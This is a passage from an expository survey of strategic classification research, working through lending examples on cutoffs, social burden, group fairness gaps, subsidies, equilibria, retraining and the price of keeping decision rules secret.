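Milli and colleagues argue that earlier work considered only the unadjusted cutoff and the Stackelberg cutoff, and that most institutions should choose a cutoff between them. A cutoff above the Stackelberg cutoff is never worth choosing, because it loses accuracy without lowering the burden.

The lower end of the range is harder to justify. In the running example, a cutoff of 0.4 has a burden of only 0.11 and an accuracy of 0.66, and no other cutoff has both a lower burden and a higher accuracy. The argument for stopping at 0.5 is that a lender that ignored gaming would choose it, which makes it a natural baseline.

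Within the range, each additional correct decision adds more burden as the cutoff rises. For 1,000 applicants, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 30 correct decisions at a burden of about 2.5 each. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 gains only 10 more, at about 10.6 each. A lender that would accept a burden of 5 for each correct decision should therefore raise the cutoff to 0.6, but not all the way to 0.7.

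Accuracy is nearly flat around the Stackelberg cutoff, so a slightly lower cutoff reduces accuracy very little. A cutoff of 0.65 lowers accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point and the burden by a fifth. The same holds wherever accuracy has a smooth peak and the burden is still rising with the cutoff at that peak.

Milli and colleagues describe three cases where one of the extremes would be a mistake. The first is a university that requires a standardised test. Taking the test can cost applicants hundreds of dollars, and if the scores improve admissions only slightly, the university may do better to drop the requirement. Dropping it removes a feature instead of moving a cutoff, but the reasoning is the same.

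Applicants may save little if they spend the money on essay coaching instead. The burden can also be non-financial. Alhanouti and colleagues cite reports of students who arrived at university exhausted from taking advanced courses they thought they needed to get in.

In the second case, an aid organisation uses a classifier to decide where to send help after a natural disaster. The qualified people are those in need, and changing their features may be extremely costly, so a strict cutoff could exclude many of them. But aid is limited, and aid given to people who game the classifier is unavailable to others. An intermediate cutoff balances the two concerns.

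The organisation could also reconsider its accuracy measure, which counts wrongly refusing aid as no worse than wrongly giving it. In the running example, if a wrongful rejection is twice as bad as a wrongful acceptance, the organisation does best by admitting everyone who starts at 1/3 or above. It then publishes a cutoff of 0.53, even if it gives burden no weight.

The third case is a new rule that people haven't yet learned to game. People can learn from each other, as self-published romance authors did when they traded tips in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. A decision-maker can't easily predict how fast such tips will spread, so Milli and colleagues suggest starting at the unadjusted cutoff and raising it gradually. In the running example, a lender that went straight to 0.7 before anyone had learned to game would be less accurate and impose a higher burden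 than one that started at 0.5.

Other work on the standard game has shown that any Nash equilibrium cutoff other than the Stackelberg cutoff is lower and has a smaller burden. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt proved that, among a broad class of assumptions about agents, assuming full rationality leads the decision-maker to the rule with the highest burden.

### Training for accuracy and welfare together

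With many features, rules can differ in more than the height of a cutoff, and the decision-maker may be able to find one that is almost as accurate as the most accurate rule but much easier on agents. Levanon and Rosenfeld look for such rules by adding a penalty to the training objective. The penalty can be for low average utility, high social burden or a lack of recourse. A rejected agent lacks recourse here if no change worth making would get them accepted. A larger weight on the penalty lets the method give up more accuracy.

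Levanon and Rosenfeld tested this on records of credit card spending and default, with simulated responses. A small weight improved all three measures considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. The flat peak in the running example suggests why this might be common, but such an improvement isn't guaranteed. They also describe a population where the qualified agents are all just above a certain point and the unqualified agents are just below it. Any rule that separates the two groups perfectly must make the qualified agents use up nearly their whole gain.

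In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) use a method that can work with any classifier. They train the classifier, calculate the burden each qualified person would face in getting accepted, and then retrain it with more weight on the people who would face the largest burden. They repeat this several times.

On census data about income, the burden on the worst-off racial group fell from 1.28 to 0.79 with one standard way of recommending changes to rejected people, and accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.82. With two other ways, the burden fell by about a third and accuracy stayed about the same. Larger weights could reduce accuracy.

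These results don't contradict the trade-off theorem, because Barrainkua and colleagues measure accuracy before anyone changes their features. The original classifier also left a lot of room for improvement. It accepted only 27% of qualified people in the racial group where that rate was lowest, and after retraining, the lowest rate for any group was 59%. Much of the burden could therefore disappear because more qualified people were accepted without changing anything.

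In Hikri and Rosenfeld's game, where agents do respond, accuracy can rise while burden falls. The decision-maker announces several possible rules and privately chooses one to apply. Cautious agents change their features only if they can satisfy all the announced rules. The burden is the average cost to qualified agents of satisfying all of these rules.

On artificial data, a classifier trained to anticipate gaming of a single known rule was 88.4% accurate. With three possible rules, accuracy rose to 99.2% and the burden was lower. Adding a rule to a fixed list can never reduce the burden, but here the decision-maker chose a whole new list, and the extra rules let it separate the groups in a way no single straight line could. In another experiment on artificial data, the burden first fell as the number of rules grew, then rose moderately. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because the agents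 don't know the rule and the cost is a straight-line distance.

Other researchers question whether burden is the right thing to reduce. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Non-linear Welfare-Aware Strategic Learning*, study agents who can improve their actual qualifications, so effort is not always a loss. They define agent welfare by how far a rule underestimates people's chances of being qualified. This measure ignores costs, and a rule that accepts everyone gets the highest possible score. They train a classifier on a weighted combination of accuracy, agents' improvement and agent welfare. On one synthetic and two real datasets, giving agent welfare more weight reduced accuracy.

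They also prove when all three goals can be maximized together for any population and costs. The decision-maker must be able to use the true outcome likelihood as its rule, and that function must be a polynomial simple enough for agents to work out from what they know about the rule near their own features. When the function is complicated and agents are poorly informed, some compromise may be unavoidable.

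Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, object that work on social burden still treats people's outcomes as a by-product of pursuing accuracy. They would start from a weighted average of people's utilities and have society or a policymaker choose the weights openly, even if the choice is to weight everyone equally.

People differ in how much a decision matters to them, and they may exaggerate if asked. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) addresses this problem for people who want a correct prediction, such as a medical diagnosis, and cannot game their features. An auction among the people in the training data makes it best for them to report honestly what a correct prediction is worth to them, and the classifier then gives more weight to those who value it more. In the paper's experiments, this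 often increased welfare with little loss of accuracy. The method would not carry over directly to loans, because an applicant who would default still wants to be approved.

Rosenfeld and Xu also point out that work on strategic classification mostly ignores limits on the supply of loans, university places and jobs. With a fixed number of places, a lower cutoff might only mean that more people spend money or effort to reach it and are then turned away.

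## Checking which groups bear the cost

Social burden is an average over all qualified applicants, so it can look acceptable even when one group bears most of it. Milli and colleagues therefore calculate the burden separately for the qualified members of each group. If group B is the worse-placed group, the social gap is group B's burden minus group A's. A wide gap can discourage qualified members of group B from applying. Those who apply and are accepted may still be behind afterwards, for example because they are repaying a loan that paid for the effort.

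Group B may be at a disadvantage because its qualified members look less qualified, or because any change to their features costs them more.

### When qualified people look less qualified

Milli and colleagues call group B "disadvantaged in features" if its qualified members tend to have lower outcome likelihoods than group A's. Formally, for every value between 0 and 1, a larger share of group B's qualified members than of group A's must have a likelihood at or below that value.

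This can happen even if both groups have equally many qualified members. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who looks at grammatical errors in job applications. Careless people make more errors, but so do careful people writing in a second language. Here are some invented numbers for 400 applicants:

| Applicants | With errors | Without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, qualified | 10 | 90 |
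| Native speakers, unqualified | 60 | 40 |
| Non-native speakers, qualified | 50 | 50 |
| Non-native speakers, unqualified | 80 | 20 |

Of the 200 applications with errors, 60 come from qualified people, so an application with errors has an outcome likelihood of 30%. An application without errors has one of 70%. Nine in ten qualified native speakers have the higher likelihood, but only half of qualified non-native speakers do.

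Milli and colleagues' first theorem on groups (Theorem 4.1) shows that the social gap is positive at every cutoff above 0 and widens as the cutoff rises. The theorem assumes that group B is disadvantaged in features, that everyone has the same outcome-monotonic cost, and that starting slightly higher reduces an agent's cost at least as much when the cutoff is high as when it is low. Smooth separable costs meet the last condition, as do costs that depend only on the size of the increase, if each further step costs at least as much as the one before.

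The reason is easiest to see with a linear cost. Raising the cutoff by one point then adds the same cost for every qualified person below it. A larger share of group B's qualified members is below the cutoff, so their average burden rises faster.

Suppose group A has the evenly spread scores of the running example, while group B has more low scores, with density 2(1 − x). A quarter of group A's qualified members score below 0.5, compared with half of group B's. The social gap at a cutoff of t is 5(2t³/3 − t⁴/2). It rises from 0.26 at the unadjusted cutoff of 0.5 to 0.54 at the Stackelberg cutoff of 0.7.

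The extra condition rules out costs that are close to a flat fee. If almost any increase cost the same, a group's burden would depend mainly on the share of its qualified people below the cutoff. In this example, the groups' shares differ most at a cutoff of 2/3, so the gap in burden would narrow as the cutoff rose above that.

### When every change costs more

Group B is "disadvantaged in cost" if every change costs its members κ times what it costs group A, with κ greater than 1. As an example of a cost in time, Milli and colleagues cite universities that let both men and women stop the tenure clock for a year after a birth. The gap between men's and women's tenure rates grew, and the suggested reason is that the men did more research that year.

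Their second theorem (Theorem 4.2) assumes that the qualified members of both groups have the same distribution of features. The social gap is then κ − 1 times the burden on group A. That burden never falls as the cutoff rises, so the gap never falls either.

If group B's costs in the running example are 10 per unit, double group A's 5, the gap between the two groups' burdens equals group A's burden. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 increases this gap from 0.21 to 0.57.

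However, 0.7 is the most accurate cutoff only if everyone's cost is 5 per unit. Group B's members can raise their scores by only 0.1, so the most accurate cutoff for them alone is 0.6. If a lender must use one cutoff for two groups of equal size, the most accurate is 0.65, where the gap is 0.46.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. Milli and colleagues point out that if social utility replaces social burden, group B is still never better off than group A, but the gap need not widen as the cutoff rises. Both measures are easy to compute for the two versions of group B:

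| Group B's disadvantage | Gap measured in | Cutoff 0.5 | Cutoff 0.7 | Cutoff 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled costs | burden | 0.21 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| Doubled costs | net utility | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Lower scores | burden | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Lower scores | net utility | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

With doubled costs, the gap in net utility at a cutoff of 0.7 is about a tenth of the gap in burden, because most of the burden gap consists of costs that nobody would incur. With lower scores, the gap in net utility is larger, but it narrows at high cutoffs, which also exclude many of group A's qualified members. A lender checking its rule for unequal effects should probably calculate both gaps.

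### The credit score study

Milli and colleagues illustrate their theorems with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Borrowers count as having defaulted if they were at least 90 days late on at least one account over the following 18 to 24 months, and as having repaid otherwise. The two groups are white and black borrowers. A typical cutoff for the best loan rates is 58.

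Among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores. At every score, the share of black repayers with that score or lower was at least as large as the share of white repayers. The chance of repayment rose steadily with the score, so a cutoff on the score works like a cutoff on outcome likelihood.

Milli and colleagues then assumed that raising a score costs α per point and plotted the social gap for cutoffs from 0 to 100. The gap widened as the cutoff rose for every α they tried, and faster for larger α. For a second set of curves, they assumed that raising a score costs black borrowers more. They thought this assumption plausible because one way to reduce debt is to earn more, and black Americans earn less on average. The gap grew even faster in these curves.

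The study uses real scores and repayment records, but it assumes the gaming. It has no data on what it costs either group to raise a score, or on how anyone responded to a new cutoff. With a linear cost, α only stretches the curve vertically, and the curve's shape comes entirely from the difference between the two score distributions. The study is good evidence that creditworthy black borrowers had lower scores, so a higher cutoff would put more of them below the line. It doesn't show how large the extra burden would be.

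### One cutoff for two groups

The theorems describe how a given cutoff affects each group. Hu and colleagues work out which cutoffs a decision-maker would choose if it must apply the same rule to two groups with different costs. They impose a single rule because few decision-makers can treat people differently by group, especially when the group is legally protected.

In their model, true labels are deterministic. With one feature, members of group A are qualified if their score before gaming is at least τA, and members of group B are qualified if theirs is at least τB. Raising a score by a given amount costs members of group B at least as much as members of group A. They assume that τB is no higher than τA, because a test may understate the ability of a disadvantaged group even before anyone games it.

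Each group has a cutoff at which no member is misclassified, which is the highest score that its least qualified acceptable member would find worth reaching. These cutoffs are σA for group A and σB for group B. Under the assumptions above, σB is never higher than σA.

1. A cutoff below σB lets in unqualified people from both groups. Raising it to σB keeps some of them out and shuts out no qualified person.
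2. A cutoff above σA shuts out qualified people from both groups. Lowering it to σA lets some of them in and admits no unqualified person.
3. Between σB and σA, the cutoff is too low to stop all of group A's unqualified members and too high for all of group B's qualified members to reach.

A sensible decision-maker therefore chooses a cutoff from σB to σA, however it weighs the two kinds of mistake. At any such cutoff, every wrongful acceptance is in group A and every wrongful rejection is in group B.

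For example, keep the costs of 5 and 10, but suppose that everyone who starts at 0.5 or above is qualified and nobody else is. Then σA is 0.7 and σB is 0.6. With evenly spread scores and groups of equal size, the mistakes are:

| Cutoff | Group A wrongly accepted | Group B wrongly rejected | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.65 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 10% | 5% |

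A cutoff of 0.55 or 0.75 would double the overall error rate. If all applicants had the same cost, whichever of the two it was, the decision-maker could classify everyone correctly. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee of near-optimal accuracy with separable costs doesn't extend to this case, because people who started with different scores can end up with the same one.

All three cutoffs in the table are equally accurate, but they affect group B very differently. They tie because costs are linear. Hu and colleagues show that if costs are proportional and each further point costs more than the last, the decision-maker prefers σA, so all the mistakes are wrongful rejections in group B. This again assumes evenly spread scores, equal groups and equal weight on both kinds of mistake. If each further point costs less, the decision-maker prefers σB. Rising costs seem more likely on a test where the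 last few marks are the hardest to gain.

The result also depends on the assumption about τA and τB. If group B's members were qualified only from 0.65 upwards, σB would be 0.75. A cutoff between 0.7 and 0.75 would then wrongly reject members of group A and wrongly accept members of group B. Under their original assumption, Hu and colleagues extend the result to any number of features with linear costs.

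### A subsidy that helps only the decision-maker

The mistakes come from unequal costs, so the decision-maker could try to reduce them by paying part of group B's costs. Hu and colleagues prove that this subsidy can leave both groups worse off.

In the paper's main example, the two groups are the same size, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. Members of group A are qualified if they score at least 0.4, and members of group B if they score at least 0.3. Raising a score from x to y costs c(y) − c(x), where c(x) is 8√x + x for group A and 12√x for group B. The decision-maker minimises its error rate plus three quarters of what it spends on the subsidy.

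Without a subsidy, the learner chooses a cutoff of about 0.398. This cutoff classifies group B perfectly but wrongly accepts members of group A who start between 0.272 and 0.4. With a subsidy, the learner pays about 44% of group B's costs and raises the cutoff to about 0.546. The new cutoff classifies group A perfectly but wrongly rejects members of group B who start between 0.3 and 0.348.

Working out the gain minus the cost for a few applicants shows who loses:

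| Group and original score | Without subsidy | With subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| B, 0.32 | 0.22 | 0 (rejected) |
| B, 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| B, 0.45 | 1 | 0.54 |
| A, 0.35 | 0.64 | 0 (rejected) |
| A, 0.45 | 1 | 0.36 |
| either, 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

No applicant gains. Those who start above the new cutoff are accepted without gaming under either rule, and those the old rule rejected are still rejected. Everyone who now has to game bears a higher cost than before, including members of group B, even after the subsidy.

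The subsidy does this by making a strict cutoff cheaper for the decision-maker. Without it, a cutoff of 0.546 would wrongly reject 13.0% of group B, which is slightly worse than wrongly accepting 12.8% of group A at the lower cutoff. The subsidy reduces the 13.0% to 4.8%, so the higher cutoff becomes worthwhile. The decision-maker's total penalty falls from about 0.064 to 0.052, even after counting what it spends. (The printed formula for that spending omits group B's share of the population, but the published subsidy is the best one only if that share is included.)

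Hu and colleagues prove that subsidies can do this, but not that they usually do. In one of their further examples with linear costs, the harm is tiny because the decision-maker pays only 0.6% of group B's costs and raises the cutoff from 0.55 to 0.552. When the subsidy is instead a fixed amount per person, they find cases where both groups lose on average, although some individuals gain.

They also note that a conscientious decision-maker can avoid the problem by classifying people the same way with the subsidy as without it. To be sure of helping group B, it has to hold the published cutoff fixed. Otherwise it could accept the same people but raise the cutoff and make them pay more, as happens to group B in the example with the tiny subsidy. But in the main example, keeping the cutoff at 0.398 would wrongly accept another 6.8% of group B, and the decision-maker would also have to pay for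 the subsidy. A decision-maker that cares only about its own penalty would not do it.

*To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) reports a more favourable result for subsidising the changes that would get a rejected person accepted. For a fixed set of revealed options, the cost to each group approaches zero as the subsidy grows, so the difference between them does too. One would expect this when the decision-maker can't respond to the subsidy by raising its requirements.

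### Which conclusions hold in both models

The two papers appeared at the same conference and reach similar conclusions from different assumptions:

| | Milli and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| True label | a probability that depends on the features | definite, with a standard that may be lower for group B |
| Changes to features | free if they don't raise the outcome likelihood | upwards only |
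| Group B's extra cost | the same multiple for every change | can vary from change to change |
| Cutoff | any | the decision-maker's best |
| Harm | cost of acceptance for qualified people | wrong decisions, and net gains of everyone |

The social gap also widens as the cutoff rises in the one-feature version of Hu and colleagues' model, at least if both groups have the same distribution of original scores. In that case, group B's qualified members start no higher than group A's, and each increase in score costs them at least as much. A higher cutoff therefore adds at least as much to their burden as to group A's.

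When labels are probabilities, the mistakes are no longer purely one-sided, because any cutoff makes both kinds of mistake in both groups. But a single cutoff still favors group A. In the running example with doubled costs for group B, the best single cutoff is 0.65, which admits members of group A who start at 0.45 or above and members of group B who start at 0.55 or above. Without gaming, the lender would admit members of both groups from 0.5.

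Whether a subsidy harms group B can depend on the measure. Suppose the lender in that example pays half of group B's costs. Everyone can now raise their score by 0.2, so the most accurate cutoff rises from 0.65 to 0.7. The social burden on group B falls from 0.92 to 0.57, but the average net utility of qualified members also falls, from 0.639 to 0.637 in group B and from 0.694 to 0.637 in group A. Judging the subsidy by social burden alone would miss this effect, which Hu and colleagues warn about.

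### Fairness rules when people game

Much research on fair classification tries to equalise a rate between groups, such as the share of qualified people accepted. Barrainkua and colleagues show why this doesn't equalise social burden. A group's burden is the share of its qualified members whom the classifier initially rejects, multiplied by the average cost for those people to be accepted. Equalising the share leaves differences in the average cost, which can arise because one group faces higher costs for the same change or starts further below the acceptance threshold.

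In their experiment on census income data, a standard method equalised that share between men and women by accepting almost nobody. The burden on the worse-off sex rose from 1.29 to 1.65 with one way of recommending changes, and by more with the other two.

A small gap between groups can be misleading too. The retraining that lowered the highest burden on any racial group from 1.28 to 0.79 left every group better off, but it also widened the gap from 0.01 to 0.16. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the burden on the worst-off group as well as the gap.

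Diana and colleagues apply the same idea to mistakes by looking for the rule that minimises the highest group error rate after agents respond. In the earlier table of mistakes, this breaks the three-way tie in favour of 0.65, where each group has an error rate of 5%. The groups are still treated unequally, because group A's errors are loans given to members who shouldn't have got them, while group B's are loans denied to members who should have.

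Fairness constraints can also backfire. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) studies classifiers that become fairer by rejecting borderline cases, where the advantaged group is overrepresented. Once agents game the rule, such a classifier can be less fair than an ordinary one. It can also be more accurate, because its stricter rule is harder to game. A decision-maker that tested both classifiers on ungamed data would wrongly expect the stricter one to be fairer and less accurate.

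*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) instead tries to reduce the difference in gaming costs directly. One way is to give each group its own cutoff, where that is allowed. In the running example with doubled costs, cutoffs of 0.7 for group A and 0.6 for group B restore the full accuracy of 0.75 and reduce the social gap from 0.46 to 0.15.

People with lower costs can do worse than others when they misread the rule. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, study agents who want the highest possible score but see the scoring rule's weights with random error. Agents who take what they see at face value put effort into the wrong features, and those with lower costs waste more effort. With one feature, the low-cost group does worse on average once the standard deviation of the error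 exceeds the true weight. If agents allow for the error, the differences between groups stay bounded and are often smallest when the rule is partly visible.

### Treating similar individuals alike

Comparing groups does not show how a classifier treats two members of the same group. In the running example with a cutoff of 0.7, an applicant who starts at 0.5 spends 1 and gets a loan, while one who starts at 0.499 spends nothing and is rejected. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* proves that, under mild conditions on the features, any fixed cutoff that rejects some people has this problem. No matter how close two people must be to count as similar, some similar pair will get different decisions and bear very different costs.

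This is less unfair than it sounds if the agents are rational, because the applicant at 0.5 has spent everything the loan is worth, and both applicants end up with a net gain of about zero. The jump matters more if we care about the loan or the spending separately, for instance because the lender has misjudged what a loan is worth to people.

The proposed remedy is to draw the cutoff at random, with a limit on how much probability can fall in any narrow range. Standard software can find the most accurate distribution under that limit by linear programming. If the lender in the running example draws its cutoff uniformly between 0.6 and 0.8, the chance of acceptance rises gradually from 0 for people who start at 0.4 to 1 for those who start at 0.6. Accuracy falls only from 0.75 to about 0.747. But agents respond to the drawn cutoff, so similar people get similar treatment only on average over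 the draws.

The loss of accuracy varies between datasets. On data generated from the distributions of American credit scores, the largest ratio of the difference in two people's treatment to the distance between them fell from 4.4 to 0.1, while the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On law school records, even the mildest limit tested reduced the F1 score from 0.68 to 0.59. It also slightly widened the difference between racial groups' acceptance rates, from 0.44 to 0.48, though stricter limits narrowed it.

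*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) points out a complication for the model of agents. If a rule has to give similar people consistent decisions, an agent's best change of features depends on the people nearby, not only on the rule and the agent's own costs.

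## Choosing whether to commit to a rule and publish it

Most of the calculations so far assume that the lender announces a cutoff to every applicant and keeps to it. The lender could instead revise the cutoff whenever new data support a different one, or keep it secret.

### Cutoffs the lender would not want to change

Suppose the lender in the running example has published a cutoff of 0.7 and applicants have responded. Everyone who started between 0.5 and 0.7 now shows a score of 0.7, and 60% of them are qualified, so the lender is right to accept them. Everyone it rejects started below 0.5 and is probably unqualified. The lender can't gain by changing the cutoff, and no applicant can gain by responding differently, so the Stackelberg cutoff is also a Nash equilibrium. In Conitzer's table, by contrast, the row player would want to switch once the column player had chosen Right.

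Some lower cutoffs pass the same test. At a cutoff of t, the applicants who raise their scores started between t − 0.2 and t, so the share of them who are qualified is t − 0.1 on average. The lender is willing to accept them if that share is at least half, which requires t to be at least 0.6. It is willing to reject the applicants who start below t − 0.2 if each of them is probably unqualified, which requires t to be at most 0.7.

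| Cutoff | Accuracy | Social burden | What the lender would do after seeing the new scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.21 | raise it, because only 40% of those who moved up are qualified |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.36 | keep it |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.57 | keep it |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.85 | lower it, to accept those who started between 0.5 and 0.6 |

Milli and colleagues prove that the Nash cutoffs always form an interval like this one, with the Stackelberg cutoff at the top and the lower end at or above the unadjusted cutoff. They assume a continuous, outcome-monotonic cost and a population where every likelihood from 0 to 1 occurs. The interval has no gaps because a higher cutoff draws its gamers from a higher band of scores, so if at least half of the gamers are qualified at one cutoff, at least half are qualified at every higher cutoff.

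If applicants can raise their scores by r, the interval in the running example extends from 0.5 + r/2 to 0.5 + r. The interval therefore widens as gaming gets easier.

Milli and colleagues see this as an argument for Nash equilibria, because a lender can choose a cutoff with a lower burden and still be in equilibrium. But the lender has only a weak reason to stay at such a cutoff. When the cutoff is 0.6, nobody shows a score between 0.4 and 0.6, so the lender would accept the same people with a cutoff of 0.5. As with the 200-book rule, the equilibrium lasts only if applicants do not expect the lender to accept scores below 0.6.

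### Whether the Stackelberg cutoff is too cautious

The Stackelberg cutoff is the best one if applicants know the rule. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, think this assumption is usually too pessimistic, because email providers and credit card companies do not fully disclose their security measures. They therefore study a game in which both sides move at once.

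The running example gives this argument some support. A cutoff of 0.6 is right 74% of the time whether all applicants game it or none do. A cutoff of 0.7 is right 75% of the time if they all game it, but only 71% if none do. If a lender is unsure how much applicants know and chooses 0.6 over 0.7, it loses one percentage point of accuracy if they all game the cutoff and gains three if none do.

If applicants know the rule, a lender that doesn't commit to it gives up accuracy and gains nothing, unless it also cares about the burden on applicants. In Milli and colleagues' model, no Nash cutoff is more accurate than the Stackelberg cutoff. Brückner and Scheffer also warned that a spammer can learn about an undisclosed filter by probing it.

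A Nash equilibrium is also a safe choice only if it is the game's only equilibrium, and in the running example every cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 is one. If applicants prepare for 0.6 and the lender uses 0.7, those who started between 0.4 and 0.6 go to the trouble of reaching 0.6 and are still rejected, and accuracy falls to 0.71.

The spam game that Brückner and colleagues study can avoid this problem by having a single equilibrium. The conditions that guarantee one require large enough penalties on the filter's weights and on changes to messages. These conditions come from the 2012 paper, which replaces a 2009 proof by Brückner and Scheffer in which Kanzow found an error. In tests on email, the algorithms reached the same equilibrium from random starting points when the penalties were large enough, and even when they were a quarter of the required size. When the penalties were an eighth of the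 required size or less, some runs reached different equilibria or none.

### What happens if the lender keeps retraining

A lender can reach a Nash cutoff just by refitting its rule to the latest data, as organisations often do when a classifier's accuracy drops. It doesn't need to know any game theory.

Suppose the lender starts with a cutoff of 0.5 and adjusts it in steps of 0.01. It raises the cutoff each time to shut out the group that gathered at the old one, but the next applicants move to the new one. The share of those gathered at the cutoff who repay starts at 40% and rises by only one percentage point a round. After ten rounds the cutoff reaches 0.60, where half of them repay and the lender no longer has a reason to raise it.

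Retraining has brought the lender to the bottom of the Nash interval, where its accuracy is 0.74. The lender didn't need to know the cost of gaming or people's scores before they gamed, both of which Hardt and colleagues' algorithm requires. While raising its threshold, the lender needed repayment records only for people it had accepted.

If the lender starts too high, at 0.8, it turns away applicants with scores between 0.5 and 0.6 who would probably repay, so it never sees them repay. If it learned that they would, refitting would drop the cutoff to 0.5, and the climb to 0.6 would begin again.

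Retraining isn't guaranteed to converge in other cases. The convergence result that Anagnostides and colleagues build on applies only to smooth losses and weak responses, so it doesn't cover even this example. A stable rule may not exist if some applicants don't respond.

### Who leads when both sides adapt

The standard game assumes that agents respond to a new rule immediately. In practice they take time, and the decision-maker may change the rule faster than they adapt. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) shows that the slower side then becomes the leader.

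If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find the best way past it, so the provider should choose the filter with their response in mind, as a Stackelberg leader would. Suppose instead that the provider retrains the filter every few hours, while spammers change their messages once a week. A spammer gains little from getting past today's filter, because it will have adapted by tomorrow. The spammers are now the leaders, even though they have announced nothing, and they should choose messages that will lead the provider to a filter that favours them.

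Zrnic and colleagues cite a case of this among ride-sharing drivers, who sometimes logged off together so that the platform's algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on.

One would expect the decision-maker to lose by giving up the lead, but sometimes both sides gain. Zrnic and colleagues prove this for a linear regression in which agents want a high predicted score and can shift their features by a distance of up to B. If the decision-maker leads, agents shift as far as they can, and it protects itself by giving the features less weight. If the agents lead, they know that a large shift will make the decision-maker cut the weights, so they hold back. With B = 2 and true weights of total length 1, the results are:

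| | Decision-maker leads | Agents lead |
|---|---|---|
| Distance agents shift | 2 | 1 |
| Average rise in predicted score | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Decision-maker's loss, beyond unavoidable noise | 0.40 | 0.25 |

If B is 1 or less, it makes no difference who moves first. The example also depends on the rule having no constant term. All agents shift by the same amount, so a decision-maker that could subtract a constant from every score would cancel the shift whether it moved first or second.

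Zrnic and colleagues study logistic regression, a standard classification method, in a setting where only unqualified agents change their features. They prove that neither side does worse when the agents lead. In simulations, both sides did strictly better with the agents leading if agents could change their features a lot and enough of them were unqualified. When 90% were qualified, or agents could change their features only half as much, it made no difference who led.

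These results treat the agents as one player whose choices affect the rule. That assumption may fit drivers who coordinate, or a few large spammers. A single loan applicant has no such influence, and so no reason to hold back now to influence next year's cutoff. A lender that retrains quickly should therefore expect something like the climb to 0.6, without the benefits in the table.

### The price of opacity

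Hardt and colleagues objected to relying on secrecy because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. In Germany, for example, a crowdsourced project collected people's data to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) mention this project in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, where they study what happens when applicants learn a secret rule imperfectly.

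They consider a firm that designs its rule f for applicants who know it, and then hides it. Applicants see some past decisions, form an estimate f̂, and respond to that. The price of opacity is the increase in the firm's error rate:

price of opacity = error(f when applicants respond to f̂) − error(f when applicants respond to f)

Hiding a given rule can reduce the number of people it accepts but can't increase it. An applicant who knows the rule will be accepted if a change worth making is enough to qualify under it, while one who has to guess may not make that change. Each person who misses out as a result adds an error if they are qualified and removes one if they are unqualified. The errors removed can't exceed the errors the public rule made. So if the share of people who miss out is more than twice the public rule's error rate, hiding the rule must increase its error rate.

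That condition is sufficient, but not necessary. In the running example it would require more than half of all applicants to miss out, which cannot happen, yet the price can still be positive:

| True cutoff | What applicants believe | Accuracy if hidden | Accuracy if published | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.710 | 0.750 | 0.040 |
| 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.750 | 0.750 | almost 0 |
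| 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.750 | 0.710 | −0.040 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.714 | 0.710 | −0.004 |

In the first row, applicants guess the cutoff only 0.01 too low. But those who start between 0.5 and 0.69 raise their scores to exactly 0.69 and all miss the cutoff, so the lender loses the whole group it meant to accept by setting the cutoff at 0.7. Guessing 0.01 too high does almost no harm. Applicants who knew they might be wrong would presumably aim a little higher, which would reduce the lender's loss but increase what they spend.

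The last two rows show that secrecy can help a lender that has not adjusted its cutoff for gaming. It can even beat the best published rule. If raising a score costs only 1.25 per unit, no published cutoff has an accuracy above 0.66, but a secret cutoff of 0.5 reaches 0.75 if applicants believe it is 0.49. If they believe it is 0.51, everyone is approved and accuracy falls to 0.50. A lender that could predict applicants' guesses would know which secret cutoff to use, and Ghalme and colleagues prove that such a firm can learn a good rule from examples much as in the standard game. But a firm that keeps its rule secret usually can't predict how applicants will respond.

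Their experiments use Hardt and colleagues' algorithm and simulated responses. In the first, scores follow a bell curve, applicants with above-average scores are qualified, and applicants can raise their scores by up to two standard deviations. The price of opacity was about 0.5 when applicants saw only a few past decisions. It levelled off at about 0.3 when they saw around 100, although their estimates of the rule were nearly perfect by then. Small errors in those estimates still affected many people because almost half of all applicants had to raise their scores to reach the cutoff.

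The second experiment used 20,222 loan requests from the lending platform Prosper. When applicants knew the rule, it was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier that nobody games, which was right 84% of the time. When they had to learn it from a small number of decisions, accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower, and with 4,096 decisions each it was still about 4 points lower. (The labels were the platform's own credit grades, so accuracy here means agreement with Prosper's assessment, not with repayment.)

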